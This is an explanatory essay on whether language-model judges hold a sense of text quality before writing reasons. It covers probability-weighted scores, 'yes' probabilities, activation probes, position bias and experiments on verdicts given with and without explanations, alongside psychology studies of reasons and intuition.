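# Whether language models can sense quality before they can explain it, and whether that sense is a reliable signal

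## What it means to judge quality before having reasons

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Companies and researchers often use language models to grade text, including text that other models wrote. A model used this way is called a large language model (LLM) judge. Suppose a teacher gives a judge a student essay, asks for a score from 1 to 9 with no explanation, and gets a 7. When the teacher asks why, the model writes a paragraph about a clear thesis, good use of evidence and a weak ending. The model produced the 7 before it had written any reasons. Something in its processing of the essay made 7 more likely than 4, and the paragraph may or may not describe what that was.

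### What the model has computed by then

The model reads the essay as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 600 English words make roughly 800 of them. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, and attention, the mechanism that connects positions in the text, mixes in information from the tokens before it. These lists are the hidden activations. At the last position, just before the score, the model turns the final activations into a logit for every token it could write next. A logit is a raw score, and the model converts logits into probabilities by

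$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable. The difference between the logits of two competing answers, such as YES and NO, is the margin.

The 7 is the judge's verdict, and the paragraph of reasons is its rationale. A judge can also write its reasons first, as a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. Every token the model writes goes back in as input, so a judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning runs through its layers 300 more times before it scores, and it can build on what it has already written. A judge that gives a one-token score right away has neither the extra passes nor the written reasoning. When the reasons come after the score, the 7 is already part of the input, and the model writes text that plausibly follows an essay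 with a 7 next to it.

In the usual language model design, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. If the request for a score comes after the essay, it cannot affect the activations over the essay. An assessment found in those activations would therefore be a by-product of reading, whereas one that appears only at the last position is a response to the request.

A pre-articulate judgement is an assessment of quality that researchers can read from a model before it has written any reasons. They can read it from the model's one-token verdict, the probabilities behind that verdict, or the hidden activations. Any procedure that turns these into a judgement is a read-out. A common one is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as "good" or "bad", without changing the model. Companies that sell a model as a service seldom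 give access to its activations, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many recent models write a chain of thought by default, and for these, researchers have to switch off the chain of thought or take the reading before it begins.

Under this definition, a pre-articulate judgement can be wrong, and it can be based entirely on a surface feature, meaning a property such as length, position or formatting that predicts a label but has no bearing on quality.

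### Confidence, fluency and feeling

A sense of quality is most easily confused with confidence in a fact. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia has high confidence in an answer that is either true or false. Researchers can check whether such numbers are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. An estimate of quality is a different quantity, because a model acting as a judge can put nearly all its probability on a score of 2 and so be highly confident that the quality is low. Where quality simply means correctness, as with the answer to a sum, confidence that the answer is right is also an estimate of its quality.

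Fluency is how probable the text itself is to the model. For a text of $T$ tokens the usual measure is the average log-probability,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

in which $x_t$ is a token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. No request to judge enters this formula. An essay full of stock phrases scores high on it, and a misspelled essay scores low, but so does an essay with an original image in every paragraph. Fluency can thus go up or down with quality depending on the texts, and anyone who claims to have found a quality signal should check that it adds something to this number.

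People often use "intuition" to mean an experience, such as a feeling that something is off. Output probabilities, probes and edits to activations measure information and its effects, but they don't test whether a model feels anything.

### Reasons and first impressions in people

The idea that a first judgement can beat a reasoned one comes from psychology, where the best-known evidence is a study of strawberry jam. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' liking for five jams with experts' ratings. The jams were the experts' favourite, the ones they had ranked 11th, 24th and 32nd, and one near the bottom of their list. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's protocol for the experiment, the experimenter throws these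 notes away, and a second experimenter, who does not know which group a student is in, collects ratings of the jams from 1 to 9.

Wilson and Schooler measured success by the correlation between each student's ratings and the experts' ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.55 for students who had written about their majors and 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a critical retelling. In their second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, analysing reasons also lowered agreement with expert opinion. They argue that looking for reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are poor guides to quality, which people then use to choose. Other students in the course study rated every attribute of every course instead, and this also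 lowered their agreement with expert opinion, apparently because it made the options look more alike.

This study is small given how much others have relied on it. Each student's correlation is based on only five jams. According to the MIT Press Reader, most students tasted all five before giving any reasons, so their memory of the tastes may have blurred. Five people in an early version gave reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to settle the question. Using agreement with experts as the standard is also open to dispute. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) cautioned that a change of attitude after giving reasons does not prove that the reflection did harm, and that reflection might even leave people better informed.

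The bolder claim, that people choose better without thinking, has held up poorly. In one early experiment, 60% of participants picked the best of several fictional cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after deliberation. A later experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. On average, about 60% chose the best option, whichever method they used. The jam study still supports a narrower claim, that having to give reasons can change a judgement and sometimes move it away from a good standard. Researchers can run the same comparison on a model by collecting its judgements with and without written reasons.

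The reasons people give after a choice can also leave out what influenced it. In a classic study, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

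Another of their studies is closer to the case of the essay. They gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read it whole, and others read it without a description of a baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported (less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale). Yet 86% of those who had read the crib description thought it had increased the impact, and students who had read a version without it predicted much the same effect. If people who never read a passage give the same account of its effect as people who did, the account probably comes from shared ideas about what makes writing moving. Nisbett and Wilson argue the same about such reports in general, though they allow that the reports are sometimes right, when the real cause is also a salient and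 plausible one. They also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies don't measure how often reports fail in ordinary life.

*Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, a philosophical reply, argues that the usual reading of the stockings study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and treats introspection as if it were reasoning or looking back. On this view, the shoppers missed a cause of their choice but may still have been able to observe themselves choosing. Either way, a language model's rationale is weak evidence about what produced its score. To find out, one can change the text and see whether the score changes. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, found that DeepSeek R1's written reasons praised vocabulary, although simpler vocabulary barely lowered its scores.

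The stocking study also gives reason to doubt first impressions. All four pairs were the same, so a preference among them could not have reflected a difference in quality. LLM judges show a similar position bias when they compare two answers.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for such expertise. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues to what is being judged, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A forecast of a single stock's price fails the first, because if public information could predict the price,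 the price would already reflect it. An expert's confidence can't replace this check, because people often feel sure without having the skill.

They also borrow the idea of a "wicked" environment, where experience teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so his hunches proved correct because he was spreading the disease.

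A language model meets the practice condition very well. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, defines intuition as understanding without explicit reasoning, and argues that training on huge amounts of text resembles the repeated experience from which people acquire it. This is mostly an argument from analogy, but the part about practice is hard to dispute. The feedback is also immediate and exact, because training compares each predicted token with the token that actually came next.

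In pretraining, a model gets feedback on how well it predicts the next token, which reflects quality only indirectly. Some of the text it predicts consists of reviews, marks, edits and complaints about other texts, and to predict these well it has to learn something about what gets praised. It is less clear whether it learns what deserves praise. Developers usually add a later stage of training on people's preferences between answers, which reflects quality more directly. But raters miss errors, and they may favour an answer for being long or sounding certain, in which case this stage is partly a wicked environment.

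The quality of feedback differs a lot by task. Code that must pass tests and mathematics with known answers give clear feedback. Feedback on the merit of a poem or the promise of a research idea is late, sparse, and disputed among experts. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional has real skill in some tasks but none in others that look similar, and they think this is the rule in people. Models' skill is probably at least as uneven.

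### Three claims about a signal

Suppose a probe on the middle layers of the teacher's judge accurately sorts good essays from bad ones. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) insist on distinguishing three claims that could follow.

The weakest sense in which a model can judge quality before having reasons is that its activations contain information that predicts the quality label. A probe shows only this. Activations also carry information about an essay's language, topic and length, much of which may have no bearing on its score.

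A stronger claim is that the activations influence the verdict. To test this, researchers have to edit the activations while the model runs and see whether the verdict changes, for example from a 7 to a 4. Even a clear effect doesn't prove that the activations influence the verdict in normal use, because a strong enough edit may change the output by a route that plays no part in an unedited run.

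The strongest claim is that the model used the quality information in judging. Supporting it requires showing that, in an ordinary run, the score would have been different if that information had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have established decodability and influence in the judges they studied, but explicitly do not claim use.

Whether the model uses a quality signal matters more for some purposes than for others. A teacher who wants to find the best of twenty essays needs only a reliable signal that can be decoded from the model. But the claim that the model sensed an essay's quality and scored it accordingly is true only if the model used that signal to produce the score.

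### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things as well, and a signal can pass one test while failing another. Four are worth separating:

- Repeatability. The same essay should get about the same judgement when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the request or the order of two answers. Running an identical input twice is too easy a test, since a read-out from fixed activations gives the same result almost by construction.
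- Agreement with good labels. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the signal ranks a random good case above a random bad one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The labels need scrutiny too. Passing a set of software tests is a firmer label than one rater's preference, and where experts disagree with each other, a signal that matches one of them perfectly has probably learned that person's habits.
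- Survival on new kinds of text. A probe that researchers train on student essays may have learned what good student essays look like. The test is to apply it, unchanged, to legal briefs or short stories.
- Survival under optimisation. People rarely want a signal only to look at. They use it for best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that the signal ranks highest, or they train a model to produce answers that raise it. Both favour answers that the signal overrates.

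A little arithmetic shows why optimisation is the hardest of these. Let the signal be $s = q + e$, with $q$ the true quality and $e$ an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with signal $s$, the average true quality is

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of a winning answer's apparent advantage is error, and the absolute amount of error grows as N grows and the winning signal rises. Selection still helps in this model. If errors are occasionally enormous, however, the top answer out of thousands may owe almost its whole rank to one of them. Training on the signal carries a further danger, because it can produce kinds of answers that were absent from any test of agreement.

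### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of the research is that models hold more information about quality than their verdicts reflect. For example, on a benchmark designed so that the more polished answer was the worse one, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time on average, while probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. This reading also fits how models learn, since they absorb many regularities from text and training doesn't guarantee that a one-token score will reflect all of them.

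The rival explanation is that the apparent knowledge comes from surface features and from the classifiers that researchers train. A probe is trained on human labels, which the judge does not use for its verdict, so the probe can learn that shorter answers tend to win on a particular benchmark. The same study partly supports this explanation. Accuracy fell to 0.686 after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, and reading the activations brought no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a rubric. But 0.686 is well above the 0.507 that shuffled labels produced, so those nine features cannot explain the whole result, though they could still explain most of it on some benchmarks.

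Part of the disagreement is about whether the knowledge of quality comes from the model or from the labels used to train a classifier on its activations. Activations are a rich description of a text, and a classifier with enough labels could learn a standard of quality from any rich description, whether or not the model had one. A useful check is to train the same classifier on the same labels with a much cruder description, such as word counts. If it does nearly as well, the standard came mostly from the labels. A method that reads quality from the activations without labels would be stronger evidence that the model itself separates good texts from bad, although someone would still have to decide which group to call good.

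## Reading a judgement from output probabilities

The least demanding methods for reading a model's judgement need neither labels nor access to its activations. Before a model acting as a judge writes a score, it computes a probability for every score it could write, and those probabilities carry more information than the score it writes.

### From probabilities to a score

Suppose a researcher asks a judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and to output only the number. The prompt ends exactly where the number should come. The researcher runs the model over the prompt once, takes the probabilities for the next token, and keeps only those of the ten permitted scores. Dividing each by their total makes them add up to 1:

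$$\tilde p(s) = \frac{p(s)}{\sum_{s'=1}^{10} p(s')}$$

The simplest read-out is the most probable score, which is also what the judge writes if it always picks its most probable token. The probability-weighted score uses the rest of the distribution too, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results:

$$\bar s = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,\tilde p(s)$$

Say answer A gets a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and answer B gets the same scores with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most probable score is 7 for both, so they tie. The weighted score for A is 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.3, and for B it is 6.7.

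Judges often sample their scores from the distribution instead. With one sampled score per answer, A beats B 56% of the time, they tie 33% of the time, and B wins 11% of the time. Averaging many samples would approach the weighted scores, but reading the probabilities gives them exactly, in one pass. However, a weighted score loses the shape of the distribution. An answer with half its probability on 4 and half on 10 gets a 7, the same as an answer with all its probability on 7.

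The third read-out replaces the scale with a question such as "is this response good?" and uses the probability of "yes":

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Models can spell a verdict in several ways, so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as a yes and all those that count as a no. They describe a sampled yes or no as a one-bit version of this number, which discards most of its information about ranking. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to each criterion of a rubric separately.

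A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a margin of 4 gives 0.98, and a margin of 8 gives 0.9997. Answers the judge rates highly therefore bunch up just below 1, but their order stays the same. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), which describes how LinkedIn labels items this way, notes that each prompt contains only one candidate, so a candidate's score can't depend on the other candidates or their order. It also notes that making the two probabilities add up to 1 does not calibrate them. Using the score to make a decision also requires choosing a threshold.

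### P(True) and G-Eval

The "yes" probability goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the model's probability of (A) P(True). They used Anthropic's own models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without any training on human preferences. Quality here means correctness, and the tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, predicting the last word of a passage, and writing code.

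Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But with no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 solved examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but did less to improve the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, although less with code and word problems than with short answers.

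Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model trained on human preferences, using questions with fixed options, and found that its probabilities were much too extreme. Dividing all logits by 2.5, known as raising the temperature, largely corrected this on three sets of questions. For example, a margin of 5 shrinks to 2, and the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.88. Because every margin shrinks by the same factor, the correction doesn't change how "yes" probabilities rank a set of answers, but it can change a ranking by weighted scores, which depend on the whole distribution.

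The probability-weighted score became popular through *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a method for grading summaries and dialogue. The model is given a criterion such as coherence and writes general steps for assessing it. It then receives the article, the summary and a form to fill in with scores only. Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but the model writes them before it sees the summary, so it scores the summary without first writing any reasons specific to it.

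They weighted the scores for two reasons. One digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often took most of the probability, and judges wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated them from 20 sampled scores. For a distribution like answer A's, the average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.14 points, which is usually small enough to tell A from B but not to separate closer answers.

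The original evidence for the weighting is modest. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, weighting raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514. For GPT-3.5 the gain was larger, from 0.346 to 0.401. On another rank measure, Kendall's tau, weighting lowered GPT-4's result from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the measure, which counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement and so does not penalise a judge for giving two summaries the same score.

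A finer score can also reproduce a bias more precisely. G-Eval with GPT-4 rated summaries by GPT-3.5 above those by professional writers, even when human judges preferred the human summary. The judges agreed with each other very little, so their preferences are a weak standard, but G-Eval scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher in every group.

### Where the score sits, and what the provider shows

Researchers have also used weighted scoring with commercial models and much longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate how well answers fit human values from 0 to 100. If the model assigns 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, the answer scores 34.

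This method requires a provider that reveals probabilities, and providers usually reveal only some of them. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses OpenAI interfaces that return the 20 most probable tokens. It gives any score missing from the list the smallest probability on the list, which slightly exaggerates the model's uncertainty. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which has the same limit with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives a missing score a probability of 0.00001. These choices matter little on a scale of five or six scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, at least 81 of the 101 scores are always missing, and the weighted average depends on which scores are on the list.

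Where the score appears in the output matters more. The judges in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* write a chain of thought first, so the researchers have to find the score's digit without mistaking the 2 in "Step 2" for it. The probabilities at that digit depend on everything the judge has just written. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used such probabilities to test whether judges had seriously considered a verdict of "conflicting", but found them uninformative. The judge had already stated its conclusion in prose, and the verdict token only repeated it. A probability that follows written reasons therefore doesn't measure a judgement made before explanation, even though researchers compute it with the same formula.

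### Written scores against probabilities

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how much reading the probabilities helps, starting with how bad ordinary scores are. It uses 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve open-weight judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters, three of them trained specifically for judging, wrote feedback on each response and then scored it. Each judge scored every response ten times, with sampled output.

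The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1 70B, gave their most frequent score in 70–80% of the runs. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B did so in 40–50%. Each run included new feedback, so some of this variation may come from the feedback rather than from uncertainty about the score.

The scores were also inflated. Qwen2.5 72B and Selene-1 gave even rejected responses an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied 42.5%, and scored the rejected response higher in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, its ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose to 11.7%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of pairs on the five-point scale. The preferences in this dataset come from GPT-4, so these percentages measure agreement with another model.

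Girrbach and colleagues then asked for a single token, either an integer from 0 to 10 or a yes or no, and read the probabilities of the possible answers. They also trained probes on the activations at the same position. The table gives the average accuracy of each read-out on ten sets of response pairs, where humans or GPT-4 had chosen the better response. Guessing would score 0.50. The researchers broke ties between written scores at random.

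| Judge | Feedback, then a score out of 10 | Weighted score | "Yes" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | – |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

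Their summary of these results, that the probability read-outs consistently match or beat written scores with gains of up to 5 percentage points, is generous. Every judge except Prometheus did better with one of the two probability read-outs than with written scores, but which one depended on the model. Weighted scores helped Llama and Selene, whose "yes" probabilities did slightly worse than their written scores. All three Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Finding out which read-out suits a new judge takes some labelled pairs, which reduces the advantage of a method that otherwise needs no labels.

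Prometheus failed because it did not follow the one-token prompts, apparently a side effect of being trained to write feedback in a fixed format. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's trouble with weighted scores to poorly calibrated logits. Another possible cause is tokenization. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a score of 10 begins with the token "1", and a read-out based only on the next token would count the best possible score as nearly the worst. Llama and Phi-4 have a single token for 10. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the problem affects the weighted scores of all three Qwen models and not their "yes" probabilities.

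It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgement. A judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on the rest scores 65% when ties are broken at random, and a continuous score can improve on that just by breaking the ties slightly better than chance. The two conditions also use different prompts, and only one includes written feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing reasons. The gain varied a lot between datasets. For Llama, weighted scores raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.75 on pairs from the Tülu dataset and from 0.72 to 0.85 on RewardBench-2, a benchmark for systems that score responses.

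### Ratings, rankings and routing

Output probabilities brought almost no benefit when judges were tested on agreement with a human's or GPT-4's rating of a single response, which requires more than putting two responses in the right order. Phi-4's correlation with the reference ratings was 0.59 whether it wrote feedback or used probability-weighted scores, and the correlations for Llama and Selene differed by only 0.01 between the two methods. The "yes" probabilities of all three judges had correlations of only 0.52 or 0.53.

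Girrbach and colleagues found that most "yes" probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which explains much of this. This bunching keeps two responses in the right order but hides most of the difference between them. It can therefore lower the usual correlation, which measures how well the scores fit a straight line. The comparison also favoured written scores, because the reference ratings came from similar five-point scales.

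Their probes show that Prometheus had useful information about quality that was not apparent from its probabilities. They trained the probes on labels either from the Tülu preferences or from a rougher rule, which counted responses by strong models as good and those by weak models as bad. Both gave nearly the same average accuracy on pairs, which for Prometheus was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for its written scores. Under the rougher rule, however, a probe could learn to recognise the style of particular models instead of quality. Girrbach and colleagues also report that results varied considerably between training runs, and that votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, were too weak a signal to train useful probes. On single ratings, the probes did worse than written scores for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B.

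Best-of-N selection requires a judge that can rank many responses. To test this, Girrbach and colleagues collected responses from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with one by GPT-5 Mini. Using weighted scores instead of written ones raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. "Yes" probabilities did about as well as written scores or slightly worse. Qwen3 14B's weighted scores had a correlation of –0.15, but a probe trained on Tülu preferences reached 0.46 with the same judge.

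These results are promising for selection, but they don't test it directly. The reference is another model's opinion, and a correlation over 22 responses can rise without the top-ranked response getting any better. The responses also came from different models, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than 22 attempts by the same model.

The last application was routing, which means choosing a model to answer a prompt before any model has answered it. Phi-4 scored the responses of 16 small models to 200,000 prompts, and the researchers tried to predict each score from the scores on the 50 most similar prompts. Similar prompts predicted the scores only weakly, and a router built this way did no better than always using the best single model. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that a router cannot predict well enough from a prompt's content which model will do well. The test is only weak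 evidence about the quality of Phi-4's scores, since good scores could also be hard to predict.

### When the first token is not a verdict

All these read-outs assume that the judge was about to give a verdict. Often it was about to write something else, such as "To compare these responses". The two verdict tokens still have probabilities at that position, so a program can pick the more probable one anyway.

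In multiple-choice tests, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable first option letter often differed from the answer chat models went on to write, and that it depended more on the prompt's format than the written answer did. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured the same mismatch in models acting as judges. They gave five open-weight judges pairs of responses in both orders and asked for a verdict of exactly one character. They compared a forced reading, which takes whichever verdict token has the higher logit, with the verdict they found in up to 500 tokens of generated text, or up to 1,500 if the first attempt produced no verdict.

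The three Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, failed to begin with a verdict on 12–49% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult technical questions, even though the researchers had switched off Qwen3's separate reasoning mode. The rate depended on details that few papers report. The 8-billion-parameter model began with a verdict on 51% of pairs when it had to answer "X" or "Y", and on 68% when it had to answer "1" or "2". On LLMBar, a set of shorter comparisons, it began with a verdict every time.

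Across the conditions, there were 924 pairs on which a judge did not lead with a verdict in both orders. When the researchers swapped the responses, the forced reading reversed on 89.7% of these pairs and the generated verdict on 47.5%. A reversal means the judge picked the same position both times, and so a different response. In 827 of the 829 forced-reading reversals, the judge picked the first position.

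For example, suppose the judge gives "To" a probability of 0.70 and "Both" 0.29, which leaves 0.008 for "X" and 0.002 for "Y". Comparing only "X" and "Y" leaves out the other 0.99 and gives an 80% preference for X. But the judge was about to start a discussion, and the gap between the two tiny probabilities may reflect only that discussions tend to start with the response that came first. That tendency stays the same when the responses swap places, so X wins again. Villuri and colleagues established that this reading consistently favors the first position, but they did not trace the cause inside the models. Their results show that these two logits are a poor place to look for a model's assessment, but don't rule out that the model already has one at this point, which a probe might find in its activations.

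The choice of reading made little difference to accuracy, which changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. A judge that always picks the first response is right exactly half the time if researchers count both orders, and the generated verdicts on these pairs were also close to chance. Anyone who looks only at accuracy could therefore miss that a forced reading overstates position bias.

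A smaller problem is that the judge sometimes opens with one verdict but reasons its way to the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where it gave a verdict first, depending on the judge. Villuri and colleagues count these cases as failures of the first token, which is fair if the aim is to predict the final verdict. In a study of judgement before explanation, they are real changes in judgement, and either verdict could be the better one.

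Villuri and colleagues tested only judges with at most 8 billion parameters, and they could measure the effect only in the Qwen3 family. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini almost always began with a verdict, so together they supplied just 19 usable pairs. Prompts designed for one-token answers may avoid most of the problem. Starting the judge's reply with words that only a verdict can follow might also do so, but the researchers did not test this.

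They recommend reporting how often a judge leads with a verdict, which requires one pass per prompt and no labels. An alternative that takes less compute than full generation is to accept the first token when it is a verdict and generate more text only when it isn't. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the generation but missed the cases in which full generation would have changed the verdict.

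## Verdicts given with and without written reasons

A language model that writes its reasons before judging tends to give a more extreme verdict. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found this at Anthropic while working on *Constitutional AI*, a method that trains a model on another model's preferences. They asked a model which of two responses better fitted a written principle, and used its probabilities for the two options as training targets. When the model wrote a chain of thought first, the text usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. The researchers had to clamp them, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. With an upper limit of 0.7, for example, 0.75 and 0.99 would both become 0.7. Clamping makes the targets less extreme, but it can't restore the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

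To find out whether reasons also improve verdicts, researchers have to use the same judge and texts and change only whether the judge writes reasons first. Some of the experiments below come close to this, but others also change the prompt, the sampling settings or the model.

### Scores with and without an explanation

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three open-weight judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judges gave their verdicts either after writing a brief explanation or without one. They compared 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the better response and half a point for a tie.

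The judges scored each response on its own from 1 to 9, scored both responses in one prompt, or named the better of the two. In each of these three formats, Wang and colleagues compared the most probable verdict with the probability-weighted one. The weighted verdict was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent, first with an explanation and then without.

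| Judge | Scoring one response, most probable score | Scoring one response, weighted score | Naming the better of two, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

When judges scored one response at a time, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with weighted scores and 1.4 points with the most probable score. Almost all of this gain came from the three small judges. Removing the explanation made little difference for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, which gained 0.6 points with weighted scores and lost 1.1 with the most probable score.

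Removing the explanation helps weighted scores more because an explanation narrows the distribution. GPT-4o's probabilities over the nine scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points after an explanation and 0.8 without one. For Llama, the figures were 0.5 and 0.8. When nearly all the probability is on one score, the weighted score is almost the same as the most probable score.

Wang and colleagues also found that, without explanations, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most probable score in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. In these tied pairs, the better response had the higher weighted score 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A judge's slight preferences therefore contain information about quality. Breaking ties this well adds about 3.7 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, which is nearly all of the advantage of weighted scores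 over the most probable score (4.0 and 7.1 points). Rounding the weighted scores to whole numbers removed most of that advantage.

Of several other ways tried to compare two distributions, the best was slightly risk-averse. It lowered each response's weighted score according to how far the distribution stretched below its average, which added only about half a point of accuracy.

### How reasons discard a slight preference

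Suppose two answers each have a gap, and a model judge scores an answer 7 if the gap doesn't matter and 6 if it does. Without writing reasons, the judge assigns answer A a 0.8 probability of a 7 and a 0.2 probability of a 6, for a weighted score of 6.8. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, for a weighted score of 6.6, so the judge shows a slight preference for A.

Now the judge writes its reasons first, always choosing the most probable next token, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. For both answers, it is more likely to conclude that the gap doesn't matter, so it writes that in both explanations, gives both answers a 7, and the preference disappears. If the judge samples its explanations instead, A wins 32% of the time, B wins 12%, and they tie 56%.

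A standard identity from statistics describes the loss. If $s$ is the score and $r$ the written reasoning, the total variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = E_r[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid r)] + \mathrm{Var}_r(E[s \mid r])$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the judge has written a chain of thought. The second is the disagreement between the chains of thought it could have written. The probabilities after a single chain show only the first part, which is zero in the example. Sampling many chains and averaging their scores would recover the preference, but it would take about 40 chains for each answer before the difference between A and B was twice its standard error.

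The example assumes that the judge's immediate probabilities match the average over all the chains of thought it might write, but training doesn't guarantee this. A chain of thought can also add information. If the judge works through a calculation and finds a mistake, its score should change, and a narrower distribution around the right score is an improvement. Wang and colleagues note that the same narrowing helps models solve numerical problems. Whether reasons help a judge should therefore depend on whether the reasoning adds more information than the narrowing removes.

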